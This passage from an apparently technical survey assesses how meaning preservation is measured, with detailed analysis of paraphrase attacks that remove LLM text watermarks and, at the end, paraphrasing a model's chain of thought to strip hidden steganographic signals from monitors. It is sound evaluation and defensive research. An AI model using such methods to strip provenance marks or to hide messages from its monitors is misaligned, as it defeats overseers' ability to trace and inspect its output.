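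Judges should do better than embeddings on sentences like B because of how they work. An embedding model compresses each text into a vector before any comparison, while a judge processes both texts together and can compare "annual" with "monthly" directly. In *REMem*'s comparison, the judge matched the human verdict on 93 of 100 answers. It wrongly accepted five with incomplete lists or mistakes about time, and wrongly rejected two valid paraphrases.

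Newer judges also seem to cope with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) had three of its authors label answers to 240 questions covering four forms of negation, and the judge's labels closely matched theirs. The judge was deciding whether an answer was correct, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether two texts agree, but the result makes older findings a weak guide to current models. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark for detecting paraphrases, the best prompt still had an average error of 20.9%.

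Judges have weaknesses that a fixed formula doesn't:

- **They depend on how the question is put.** *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks, comparing reworded prompts with exact repeats of the same prompt. Rewording reduced agreement almost everywhere, which is awkward for a tool meant to recognise that two wordings mean the same.
- **They depend on language.** *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) used 419 items and found lower accuracy in Chinese, and in text that switched between Chinese and English, than in English. Language switching also often made the verdict more sensitive to the order in which the answers appeared.

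These measures are usually checked against human ratings, but people don't always agree either. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five annotators rated 450 rewritten lines of dialogue on a five-point scale. Their agreement on whether the meaning was preserved was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower for naturalness (0.56) and overall usability (0.55).

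The near-unanimous verdicts on Li and colleagues' sentences suggest that people readily agree that a deliberate reversal changes the meaning, but differ over matters of degree, such as whether a plausible implication or a less specific word is close enough. Both were among the cases that divided Bhagat and Hovy's annotators. The two people who agreed about meaning in Li and colleagues' study differed over fluency. On one set of sentences, one thought 36% had become more fluent and the other thought 26% had.

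People and LLM judges can also apply different standards while agreeing on which system is better. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), both scored rewrites for 40 queries. People gave one method 85 and another 65, while the LLM judge gave them 55 and 47.5, but both ranked the methods in the same order. An LLM judge may therefore be adequate for ranking two paraphrasers but unreliable for estimating how often either preserves meaning.

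Agreement statistics can mislead when most rewrites are good. Suppose two raters each accept 95 of 100 rewrites but reject different ones. They agree on 90% of cases. By chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, is slightly below zero. This is why chance-corrected agreement on preservation is low in *Beyond Similarity*. Conversely, raw agreement can be high even if a judge misses every failure. In *Brittlebench* (2026), an LLM judge found only five failures in 2,400 altered test questions and agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would do equally well if the humans had rejected 6%. On a separate five-point rating of paraphrase quality, the rank correlation between judge and humans was a modest 0.45.

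### Success on a task

The most direct test of sameness of use is to give people or models each text and see how well they perform. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, provide a suitable formula. Let Y be the right answer, X what the reader already knows, Z the text, and u a score for the reader's decision. The value of the text is

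I(Z) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X),

where each U is the expected score of the best reader in some chosen family, with or without the text. If u is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, I(Z) is the gain in accuracy. Two texts are then equally useful for the task if they produce the same gain.

The loan officer approves full-time workers who spend under $20,000 a year. If half of the applicants qualify, guessing gives 50% accuracy. With sentences like the original, or like A, the officer gets every case right, a gain of 50 points. If every "annual" became "monthly", the officer would multiply the spending figures by twelve and refuse practically everyone, so accuracy would return to 50% and the gain would be zero.

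But this depends on the family of readers. An officer who knew that months and years are always confused in the files could correct the error and recover the full 50 points. The formula uses the best reader in the family, so someone testing for preserved meaning should restrict the family to readers who take the text literally.

Task success also can't detect a difference between the two versions if the reader can answer without reading either. And a single task tests only the facts it needs, as with the clerk who sorts loan files by employment.

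### Tests that separate meaning from wording

Researchers have known about the problem with word overlap for years. PAWS, a 2019 dataset, contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, and models failed on such pairs until they were trained on similar ones. Such a dataset can show that a measure accepts pairs that differ in meaning, but finding out why also requires faithful rewrites that share few words with the original.

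In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) built four rewrites of each of 20 sentences. Two keep the original meaning and two change it, and each pair has one rewrite with similar wording and one with different wording. He then tested nine configurations of embedding models on two tasks. The main statistic is AUROC, the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than an unfaithful one, where guessing gives 0.5.

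When he compared similarly worded reversals with differently worded agreements, the reversals almost always scored higher. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 configuration-task combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest. When he held the wording equally close, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two strongest models separated outright reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

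Some embeddings contain quite a lot of information about negation, contrary to the usual explanation that they contain none. But differences in wording affect the score so much more that a single threshold can't use that information.

Frias also audited a deployed system that was supposed to raise an alarm when an AI rewrite changed an instruction, using a cosine below 0.60 as the trigger. None of 56 meaning-changing edits triggered it, since they all scored between 0.83 and nearly 1. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The system did especially poorly on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities. The tests were small, with ten pairs for each cell of the design, labels from one annotator and only one deployed system, but missing all 56 edits is hard to attribute to chance.

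Larger studies find the same kind of error at lower rates. Li and colleagues converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, changed one element by rule, and generated new sentences from the altered graphs. In one case the original was "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it." The altered version had "don't need", while the true paraphrase was "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it." Across about 13,000 such triples and 29 embedding models, the altered sentence often scored at least as high as the paraphrase:

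| Edit | Example | How often the altered sentence scored as high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "Big" becomes "small" | 31% |
| Negation | "Need" becomes "don't need" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | The snake bites the tiger; the tiger bites the snake | 21% |
| Missing detail | The sentence no longer names the victim | 10% |
| More general word | "Snake" becomes "animal" | 9% |

Scores depended heavily on how freely the true paraphrases reworded the original. When paraphrases kept most of the original's words, the best model scored 0.95 on a combined accuracy measure and the lowest-ranked model scored 0.89. When paraphrases varied more, the same two models scored 0.80 and 0.34. The second condition is closer to what paraphrasers do when they try to remove a watermark or a hidden signal.

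*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages by testing whether a translated sentence was closer to its English original or to an altered English version. Negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect, and replacing a word with a more general one was among the harder ones, roughly the opposite of the earlier ranking. However, *ALEE* set the altered sentence against an exact counterpart instead of a loose paraphrase. These results don't support a fixed list of safe and unsafe edits.

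Two other patterns in their results are more stable. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs on one dataset and by 16% on another, although each altered paragraph contained only one changed sentence. Accuracy also correlated with the amount of training text in a language, at 0.73–0.77. For Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, models typically scored 10–20% below their own averages. Using a larger model didn't fix these problems. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.80 across the datasets, while LaBSE, roughly a tenth as large, reached 0.88. A law that covers every official EU language would have to account for such differences.

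Embedding models may do worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers, one giving a 20% stake and the other 5%. The models picked the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better than chance with four-digit numbers. This test is harder than recognising a changed figure, because the model must also represent that 20 is more than 15. Still, the result fits Frias's finding on quantities and gives little reason to trust an embedding score on a loan file.

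### Choosing a threshold

A principled choice of τ starts with labelled pairs, some faithful and some not. Let FA(τ) be the share of unfaithful rewrites that the threshold accepts and FR(τ) the share of faithful ones it rejects. If a proportion π of rewrites are unfaithful, and the two errors cost a and r, the best threshold minimises

π · a · FA(τ) + (1 − π) · r · FR(τ).

The right values of a and r depend on the use. Someone checking medical instructions should set a far above r, while someone collecting training data might reasonably do the opposite.

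People often reuse a similarity threshold that someone else chose. Frias read the code of nine systems that compare texts by cosine similarity and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. At five thresholds in use, balanced accuracy never exceeded 70% and had a median of 52.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful pairs. Wieting and colleagues kept training pairs with a similarity of at least 0.4, and mention earlier work that required 0.7. Those cut-offs were meant to remove noise from a large dataset, which is no reason to treat 0.7 as the point where two texts start to mean the same thing.

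Morris and colleagues showed in 2020 how much results depend on this choice. They studied adversarial text, in which an attacker makes small edits to fool a classifier while trying to preserve the meaning for human readers. When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgments and made the grammar checks stricter, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, because much of the apparent success had come from edits that people didn't accept.

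Human labels don't completely solve the problem, because the best threshold varies. In Frias's tests, the best cosine threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by a median of 0.26. When he adjusted for word overlap, balanced accuracy was 75% on one collection of test texts but only 53% on another from a separate authoring session. An NLI model did no better, with its AUROC dropping from 0.83 to 0.53. The best threshold also depends on the embedding model. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that these measures perform differently with different embeddings, so readers learn very little from "similarity above 0.8" if a study doesn't name the model.

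### Baselines

Even a well-chosen scale needs reference points. Raw BERTScores occupy a narrow range, so two unrelated sentences can receive what looks like a high score. *BERTScore* (2019) corrects for this by averaging the score b over a million pairs of random sentences and rescaling:

S′ = (S − b) / (1 − b).

If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.93 would become 0.53. After rescaling, unrelated sentences score around 0 and identical ones score 1. This makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't change the ranking of rewrites or correct any of the measure's errors.

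Random sentences are also too easy a comparison, because any rewrite that stays on its original's topic should score higher than a random sentence, even if it gets the details wrong. Two independent answers to the same prompt are a better baseline, since they share a topic and usually a style, but neither is a rewrite of the other. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) used this baseline for a watermark test. Its paraphrases had a rescaled BERTScore of 0.63 against the originals, while two answers to one prompt scored 0.13. The gap is good evidence that the paraphrases kept much more than the topic. It can't establish that they kept every number and every "not", because a paraphrase could describe the same events as its original but give a different figure.

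A study that scores rewrites by similarity needs a baseline of small edits that change the meaning. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) inserts "not" at some point in a sentence, inserts a harmless word at the same point, and compares how far each insertion moves the embedding. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. If a study's rewrites score 0.96 and reversals of the same texts score 0.98, the score provides no assurance that the rewrites are faithful.

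### Optimising against a measure

All the error rates so far come from rewrites that were not selected for their scores. But a rewriter may generate many candidates and keep one that passes, or train on the score as a reward. Wieting and colleagues suggest similarity as a reward for training language generators, and P-SP is attractive for this because it is fast. Both methods also favor rewrites that the measure wrongly scores as preserving meaning.

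Suppose a measure wrongly accepts 2% of unfaithful rewrites, which would be excellent by the standards above. If a search tries 100 unfaithful candidates and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Real errors aren't independent, and a model trained on the score can learn which kinds of mistake the measure misses and would then make them regularly.

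P-SP ignores word order, so shuffling a sentence's words at random leaves its P-SP similarity to the original at 1, while destroying nearly all of its three-word sequences. Earlier researchers looked for the same meaning in new words by selecting paraphrases with a similarity above 0.7 and fewer than half of their three-word sequences in common. A rewriter rewarded only for these two quantities could score highly by producing nonsense. Adding a fluency requirement would exclude the nonsense, but "The tiger bites the snake" would still pass as a rewrite of "The snake bites the tiger".

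P-SP's training does little to prevent this, because its non-paraphrases are other sentences from the same batch of data, and few of those would differ from the original only by a swapped name or an added "not".

Choosing a measure also calls for caution, because a high place on a public leaderboard doesn't guarantee that a model is sensitive to small changes in meaning. Li and colleagues compared their results with MTEB, a popular benchmark for embedding models. The best small model on MTEB came about twentieth of 29 on their freshly generated sentences, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.54. Some difference is natural, since MTEB covers many tasks besides similarity.

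A researcher who uses one measure to select rewrites should therefore also report another that played no part in the selection, preferably of a different kind. P-SP and a second sentence-embedding model might miss mostly the same errors, whereas questions about names, numbers and negations would test for errors that both miss. People should also check a random sample of the rewrites after selection, because checking the paraphraser's typical output beforehand would miss the errors that selection makes more common.

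## Sameness of meaning in tests of watermark removal

A watermark removal attack succeeds only if the text stays useful, because destroying the text would defeat any detector. Studies of removal therefore need to measure both how often the detector misses the watermark and how much of its usefulness the text keeps. Most studies report the detector's miss rate to a tenth of a percentage point but include little or no information about the text's usefulness.

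### Two conditions that studies often merge

"Useful" has two meanings here. Let p be the prompt, y the watermarked response and y′ the changed text. The similarity condition requires y′ to mean the same as y:

S(y, y′) ≥ τ.

The quality condition requires y′ to answer the prompt about as well as y did:

Q(p, y′) ≥ Q(p, y) − δ,

where Q scores how good a response is and δ is the loss of quality that the attacker would accept. The similarity condition ignores the prompt, and the quality condition never compares the two responses with each other.

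A response can be as good as the original without keeping its meaning. If someone asks for a weekend trip from Vienna and the model recommends Bratislava, a response that recommends Graz may serve the person equally well, but it is not a paraphrase. A response can also keep the meaning and still fail, as when the prompt asked for a limerick and the rewrite is in prose. If the original contained a mistake, a faithful paraphrase repeats it, while a rewrite that corrects it is a better answer with a different meaning.

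Which condition matters depends on what the attacker wants. A student who needs an essay on the French Revolution will be happy with any good essay, but someone who wants to pass off a model's analysis of a particular contract needs to keep its findings. The prompt also matters. For translation, the two conditions almost coincide, because all good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing.

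If a model answers the same prompt twice, the second answer meets the quality condition but would fail any sensible similarity threshold. It is on average exactly as good as the first, since the same model wrote both. But in the baseline that te Lintelo and colleagues used for their paraphrases, two such answers had a rescaled BERTScore of only 0.13, against 0.63 for a text and its paraphrase.

### The impossibility argument

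In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible, even when the key stays secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses. The proof has four premises:

1. **A judge of quality.** The attacker can find out how well a response answers the prompt. This doesn't require the ability to write such a response.
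2. **A source of changes.** The attacker can obtain random variations of a response, and a reasonable share of them are no worse than what they replace.
3. **Mixing.** An attacker who keeps only the harmless variations takes a random walk among good responses. After a feasible number of steps, the walk has nearly forgotten where it began: the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε from what it would have been with another starting point of the same quality.
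4. **Few false alarms.** The detector flags at most a share α of texts that someone produced without the key. Any usable watermark needs this property.

The key influenced only the text at the start of the walk. Since the walk forgets its start, the final text is almost independent of the key, and the detector treats it almost like any unmarked text. It flags the final text with probability at most

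α + ε.

If the false-positive rate is 1% and ε is 2%, the detector would catch at most 3% of the attacked texts. Their quality would not fall, because the attacker rejects every variation that lowers it.

This proof does not use the similarity score S. If anything, the third premise tends to lower similarity, because a walk whose output no longer depends on the starting text preserves only the meaning that the prompt required. In the example of the trip, Vienna may become Graz.

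With the similarity condition added to the same proof, the attacker walks only among texts that mean the same as y. If the watermark affected only the wording, the walk still removes it, because the final wording no longer depends on the original wording. But if the key influenced the meaning, every text on the walk keeps that meaning, so the final text still depends on the key. An attacker who has to preserve meaning may therefore be unable to remove such a mark, even though an attacker who only needs a good answer can.

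Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack on three text watermarks, including the green-list design, and on image watermarks. The attack removed all of them with minor losses of quality.

The premises are open to dispute, starting with the judge's reliability. If a judge wrongly accepts a damaging change once in every hundred accepted steps, and the errors are independent, then a walk of 100 accepted steps has a 63% chance of including at least one damaging change. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging a response is easier than writing it, and that better models will make better judges. That seems right for questions with checkable answers, but it is less clear for a long report, where one wrong figure can do the reader serious harm and the judge may miss it.

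Mixing is harder to verify. Small changes may never lead from one good response to another if everything in between is bad. For instance, you can't turn a proof by induction into a proof by contradiction by changing one sentence at a time and keeping the proof valid at every step. But the attacker can still remove a mark in the wording by varying the wording, even if the walk never reaches a different proof.

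A more practical reply is that the theorem doesn't address how much effort removal takes. Many people will never try to remove a watermark, and one that survives copying and light edits can still be detected in their text. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing strong watermarks from weak ones, which only have to withstand a specified set of changes. That set is usually defined as "all changes that preserve the meaning", which brings back the similarity condition and the problem of measuring it.

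### How recent studies checked meaning

te Lintelo and colleagues trained a green-list preference into a few components of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their many sub-networks. The mark sits in the model's weights, so it survives if someone steals the model. When a model from another family paraphrased the output, detection at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for one model, OLMoE, and from 91.6% to 57.0% for another, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts after the same paraphrasing, so the detections that remained were real.

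The study concludes from a BERTScore of 0.63 that the paraphrases preserve the meaning, although that score can't rule out reversed claims or altered figures. The study also set no minimum score for paraphrases.

The same study applied a stricter standard to an attack that disabled parts of the model itself. Before running that test, the researchers decided to count the attack as removal only if detection fell below 50% and the model lost no more accuracy than it would from ordinary fine-tuning, which was 1.1 points for one model and 1.3 for the other. One version of the attack lowered detection to 43.4% and 34.8% but reduced accuracy by 3.5 and 3.8 points, so it did not count. A similar rule for paraphrases would have made the headline figures much easier to interpret.

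Only one of the studies compared here scored how well the attacked text responded to its prompt. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, watermarked translations from German and scored them with COMET, a neural measure of translation quality. Paraphrasing lowered the score from 85.5 to 79.3 for the green-list watermark, from 85.2 to 75.4 for SemStamp, and from 85.0 to 80.1 for their own scheme, SeqMark. These losses are large compared with the effect of watermarking itself, which changed COMET by at most 0.3 points for any of the five watermarks in their main experiment.

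Le and colleagues found that paraphrasing made translations worse, and they infer that current paraphrasers can't maintain a translation's quality. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it followed an older paper's procedure, so a stronger paraphraser might do better. They also give no detection rates after paraphrasing, so it is unclear whether the rewrites had lost the watermark.

The other four studies report detection after an attack but no check of whether the attack changed the meaning. *SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) compared two versions of its watermark with 12 others under four paraphrasers. One paraphraser was a recent general-purpose model instructed to preserve the original meaning, but the paper does not report whether it did. The paper's two quality scores both describe the text before the attack. Perplexity indicates how predictable a text is to another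 language model, and MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones.

*PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise used perplexity to measure quality. Its tests included three paraphrasers, translation into Spanish and back, and random deletion of up to 30% of the words. Perplexity would be a weak check of meaning even on the attacked text, because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. In one of the paper's examples of a paraphrase, a sorcerer in the original story makes a captive "into a clown-like character", and in the rewrite he casts a spell to do it. The original sentence doesn't mention a spell, but it plausibly implies one, so the paraphrase is probably acceptable.

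In *PASA*, Ai and He (2026) call their attacks "semantic-invariant", which makes preserving meaning part of the definition. The attacks include rewriting the text with a dedicated paraphraser and replacing 30% or 50% of the tokens with a language model's suggestions.

Youbi Idrissi, Millunzi and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature Matters*, go furthest in this direction. They hid 30% of the tokens in each text, had the language model BERT fill the gaps one at a time, and called the result a paraphrase. BERT chooses words that fit the context, which need not be synonyms of the originals. In the sentence from the loan file, it might restore "annual" or choose "medical" or "monthly". The procedure would hide three of that sentence's ten words. If five of the ten carry the facts, there is an 11 in 12 chance that it hides at least one of those five. The new watermark did well in this experiment,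 which is a reasonable test of random word replacement but weak evidence about paraphrase.

| Study | Change to the text | Measure of the changed text | Threshold | Baseline | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Paraphrase by another model | Rescaled BERTScore, 0.63 | None | Two answers to one prompt, 0.13 | None reported |
| Le and colleagues | Paraphrase of translations | COMET, 75.4 to 80.1 | None | The same schemes before the attack, 85.0 to 85.5 | None reported |
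| Gumma and colleagues | Four paraphrasers; inserted, deleted and reordered sentences | None reported | None | None | None reported |
| Huo and colleagues | Three paraphrasers, back-translation, deleted and replaced words | None reported | None | None | None reported |
| Ai and He | Replaced tokens and several paraphrasers | None reported | None | None | None reported |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 30% of tokens hidden and refilled | None reported | None | None | None reported |

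Studies that propose a new watermark have a partial excuse for not checking whether the attacked texts keep their meaning. If some of those texts are garbled, the attack was harsher than it needed to be, and a watermark that survived it would probably survive a gentler one. The missing check therefore casts little doubt on a high detection rate, but it makes the low rates in the same tables, which usually belong to competing watermarks, less trustworthy.

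### How the measure changes the verdict

In Gumma and colleagues' tests on one language model, Qwen3-1.7B, detection rates varied widely with the paraphraser. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector for the green-list watermark caught 88.4% of texts after rewriting by a paraphraser called Parrot, 80.4% after Pegasus, 45.4% after DIPPER, and 10.6% after the general-purpose model. Parrot and Pegasus reword one sentence at a time, while the other two rewrite the whole document. For SEMFIELD-PL, the stronger of the paper's own two watermarks on this model, the rates were 95.8%, 94.6%, 85.8% and 76.0%, in the same order.

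Now suppose that a study counts only the rewrites that pass some check of meaning. Averaging the rates for the paraphrasers that pass gives:

| Rewrites that pass the check | Green-list watermark | SEMFIELD-PL |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot and Pegasus only | 84% | 95% |
| All four | 56% | 88% |
| The general-purpose model only | 11% | 76% |

The green-list watermark looks fairly robust in the first row and useless in the last. A defensible procedure could produce either result. The general-purpose model was told to avoid the original's words where possible, so a measure based on shared words would reject most of its output and keep rewrites that change fewer words. An LLM judge might instead accept the fluent rewrite and reject texts with errors from two small, older paraphrasers. Nobody has scored these texts for meaning, so it is unknown which row is closest to the truth.

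Huo and colleagues report a starker case. The green-list detector initially caught all the book summaries written by Mistral-7B and by OPT-1.3B, a smaller and older model. After Pegasus paraphrased them, it caught 84.2% of Mistral-7B's summaries and 1.4% of OPT-1.3B's. The paraphraser may have mangled the weaker model's prose, or the detector may be at fault. A similarity score for each set of paraphrases would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

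An attack succeeds on a text when the detector misses the watermark and the meaning survives. A study that reports detection and similarity only as separate averages can leave unclear how often both happen. In te Lintelo and colleagues' test on OLMoE, the detector missed 65.1% of the paraphrases. Suppose a careful check found 20% of all the paraphrases unfaithful. The attack would have succeeded on 45.1% of texts if the detector missed every unfaithful paraphrase, and on 65.1% if it missed none of them. Finding the actual rate requires counting the texts that meet both conditions. The detector had also missed 4.7% of the texts before paraphrasing, and those should not count as successes for the attack.

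Research on image watermarks has the same difficulty with other measures. The simplest, such as peak signal-to-noise ratio, compare pixels. This ratio is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a higher value means a closer match. Brightening a whole photograph by 10 levels gives 28 decibels, although most people would hardly notice. Altering 400 pixels out of a million by 200 levels each gives 36 decibels, though this could change a digit on a road sign. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. They match human judgments of likeness better, but a small change to the sign can still have little effect on the distance when the rest of the image stays the same. Neither kind of measure tests the quality condition, because someone who asked for a picture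 of a beach may be content with a different beach.

### Watermarks placed in meaning

Paraphrasing weakens watermarks based on word choice, so several groups have tried to base the watermark on the meaning of sentences. The language model drafts several candidates for the next sentence, and an embedding model turns each into a vector. A secret key determines which regions or directions of the embedding space count as marked, and the software keeps a candidate whose vector matches. A rewrite with the same meaning should have a vector close to the original and so keep the watermark.

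In PMARK, a scheme by Huo and colleagues, the model drafts 64 candidates. The software measures how far each candidate points along a fixed direction in the embedding space and keeps the upper or lower half, depending on the key. It repeats this for three more directions, which leaves four candidates, and picks one at random. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, the detector still caught 95–98% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 69–80% for SemStamp, the best earlier scheme of this type.

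The paper also offers a guarantee that depends directly on the similarity measure. Let d be one minus the cosine between the embeddings of a sentence and its rewrite. Scaled to length 1, the two vectors are √(2d) apart, so the sentence's position along any direction moves by at most √(2d). The rewrite can move the sentence across the median, and so erase that piece of evidence, only if the sentence started within √(2d) of the median. For a single direction, the probability of removal is therefore at most the share of sentences within that distance.

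The band is usually too wide to be useful. Huo and colleagues found that sentences' positions mostly lie within 0.08 of zero, with a median close to zero. A rewrite with a cosine of 0.9 has d = 0.1, so √(2d) is about 0.45. Nearly every sentence lies within that distance of the median, so the upper bound on the probability of removal is about 100%. The bound drops noticeably below that only when the cosine is above roughly 0.997, which few real paraphrases reach. The theorem therefore does little to explain the scheme's robustness to paraphrase, which was found experimentally.

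Ai and He's theory makes the dependence on a definition of meaning explicit. They assume a function that sorts all texts into K classes, and let the attacker replace a text with any other text in its class. If P_k is the probability that the model's output falls in class k, and α is the permitted false-positive rate, then even the best possible detector misses at least

Σ max(P_k − α, 0)

of the marked texts, summed over the classes. If the classes are equally likely and K is at most 1/α, this equals 1 − Kα. With α at 1%, a definition of meaning that distinguishes four classes of text forces the detector to miss 96%. With 50 classes the minimum is 50%, and with 95 classes it is 5%. The coarser the notion of sameness, the more an attacker can change without, officially, changing the meaning, and the less any watermark can do about it.

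PASA, the working scheme, applies the idea to tokens instead of whole texts. It sorts the vocabulary into only four clusters but collects a little evidence at each position, so it can detect nearly all unedited texts. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so thousands share a cluster, quite possibly including "annual" and "monthly". If so, swapping those two would leave the mark intact and count as preserving the meaning. On texts paraphrased by DIPPER, PASA caught 54–59% at a false-positive rate of 1%, depending on how freely DIPPER reordered the text, while the green-list detector caught 31–48%. That is a real improvement, but with clusters this broad, it is hard to attribute to meaning in any ordinary sense.

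Translation is the hardest case for a mark of this kind. If every acceptable output means the same thing, there is only one class, and the formula gives a minimum miss rate of 99%. In practice, Le and colleagues found that the embeddings of 100 good translations of a sentence had an average cosine of 0.97 with one another, so earlier schemes tended to put all of them inside a marked region or all of them outside. SeqMark subtracts the average of these embeddings from each one, which lowers the average cosine to 0.01, so the key can be used to separate the translations. The mark then depends on small differences between them, which Le and colleagues acknowledge a good paraphraser could alter without changing the meaning.

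SEMFIELD adds up the embeddings of all the sentences in a document and tests the direction of the sum, so the order of the sentences doesn't affect its score. "She insulted him. He left." and "He left. She insulted him." get the same score, although a reader would see two different stories. The SEMFIELD-PL detector also caught 79–84% of documents after 80% of their sentences were deleted. This is useful to a provider who wants to trace excerpts, but it also suggests that the watermark depends more on a document's gist than on its particular claims.

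All these schemes share the weaknesses of their embedding models. Frias found that an edit reversing an instruction can leave its embedding almost unchanged. A watermark that depends on the embedding would often survive such an edit, and the detector would then attribute the altered text to the provider's model, even though the model wrote the opposite. Le and colleagues warn more generally that someone can exploit a robust watermark to falsely attribute harmful text to the provider. A faithful rewrite in very different words may change the embedding more than a reversal does and lose the watermark.

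A fair test of these schemes needs a different kind of measure from the watermark's own embedding model. If a study used that model to decide which rewrites preserved the meaning, it would select the rewrites whose embeddings had moved least, which are also the ones most likely to keep the mark. The watermark would then look robust largely because of how the rewrites were selected.

The quality of the marked text also matters. When Gumma and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more varied, detection after the harshest paraphrase rose from 66.4% to 91.8%. But perplexity also rose, from 6.9 to 34.7, and they describe the selected sentences as potentially unnatural and awkward. An attacker who only has to match the quality of the marked text has an easier job when that text is poor, and a paraphraser might even improve it. Studies should therefore compare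 attacked text with both the marked version and what the model would have written without a watermark.

### Repeated rewriting

Serious work on paraphrase attacks began in 2023. Krishna and colleagues introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with settings for how much to change the vocabulary and word order, and Sadasivan and colleagues showed that repeated paraphrasing weakens detection further. Both results are now mostly outdated as measures of what an attacker can do. In Gumma and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B, one pass by a general-purpose model left a quarter as many green-list detections as DIPPER did.

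In a more recent large-scale study that Corradetti cites, detection fell from 87.9% on the original outputs to 4.86% after five rewrites. If the proportion was the same each time, each rewrite removed about 44% of the remaining detections. Corradetti quotes the figures as an example of how the field scores attacks, but gives neither a false-positive rate nor a similarity score. If the false-positive rate was 5%, a detection rate of 4.86% would mean that the mark was gone, while at 0.1% a trace would remain. Small changes of meaning can also add up, so without a similarity score the reader can't tell whether the fifth version still means what the first did.

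Researchers score a chain of rewrites by comparing the first text with the last, which Corradetti argues discards information. One chain may go directly to its final version, while another passes through three languages and arrives at a text with the same meaning. A similarity score for the first and last texts doesn't distinguish between these attacks.

He makes this precise with embeddings. Each text in the chain is a point on a sphere, and each rewrite is the smallest rotation that carries one point to the next. Multiplying the rotations gives a single rotation R for the whole chain, which he factors as

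R = R_dir · H.

R_dir is the direct rotation from the first point to the last, and the usual similarity score depends only on R_dir. H is the rotation added by the detour through the texts in between. On an ordinary sphere with one intermediate text, H is a turn by an angle equal to the area of the triangle that the three points form. Corradetti proves that R_dir and H are independent, so a chain of texts can end at any point with any value of H.

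He also proves a more practical result about detectors. The signal left in a green-list watermark is proportional to the number of positions at which a token and the h tokens that determine its split all survive. Suppose h is 1 and half the tokens survive. If they form one unbroken block, about half the signal survives. If they are scattered at random, a quarter does, as in the formula by Delbianco and colleagues for independent edits. If no two neighbouring tokens both survive, no signal is left. Three rewrites could thus keep the same number of tokens, and conceivably the same amount of meaning, but leave very different amounts of signal for the detector.

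This shows that neither a similarity score nor a count of changed words can predict detection. It doesn't show that the route matters, because the detector receives only the final text and gives identical scores to two chains that end in the same words. A chain could pass through three languages and return to the original wording, with a large H and the watermark intact. Detection depends on which runs of tokens the final text shares with the first, which is still a comparison of endpoints, but a more detailed one.

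The intermediate versions are more useful for checking meaning. If the fifth rewrite gives an applicant's expenses as monthly instead of annual, the earlier versions show which rewrite introduced the error and whether the detector had already stopped finding the watermark before then. If it had, the attack succeeded on a text that kept its meaning, and the later error doesn't change that result.

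## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to strip hidden signals

The paraphrase defence must destroy any hidden signal in a model's chain of thought while keeping the reasoning that leads to the answer. A useful test scores both on the same rewrites, because deleting the text would remove the signal but lose the reasoning, and copying it would keep both.

### Measuring the two demands

Hidden signals have a natural unit, the bit, which is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Roger and Greenblatt count the bits that survive. If each answer hides a random message of n bits, and the decoder perfectly recovers a share f of the messages after paraphrasing, they estimate the surviving information per answer as

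C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

If the decoder recovers every message, C equals n. If it recovers 5% of 30-bit messages, C is about 1.2 bits. The formula treats a message with a single wrong bit as lost, so it can underestimate how much information got through. Two other approximations gave similar results, however.

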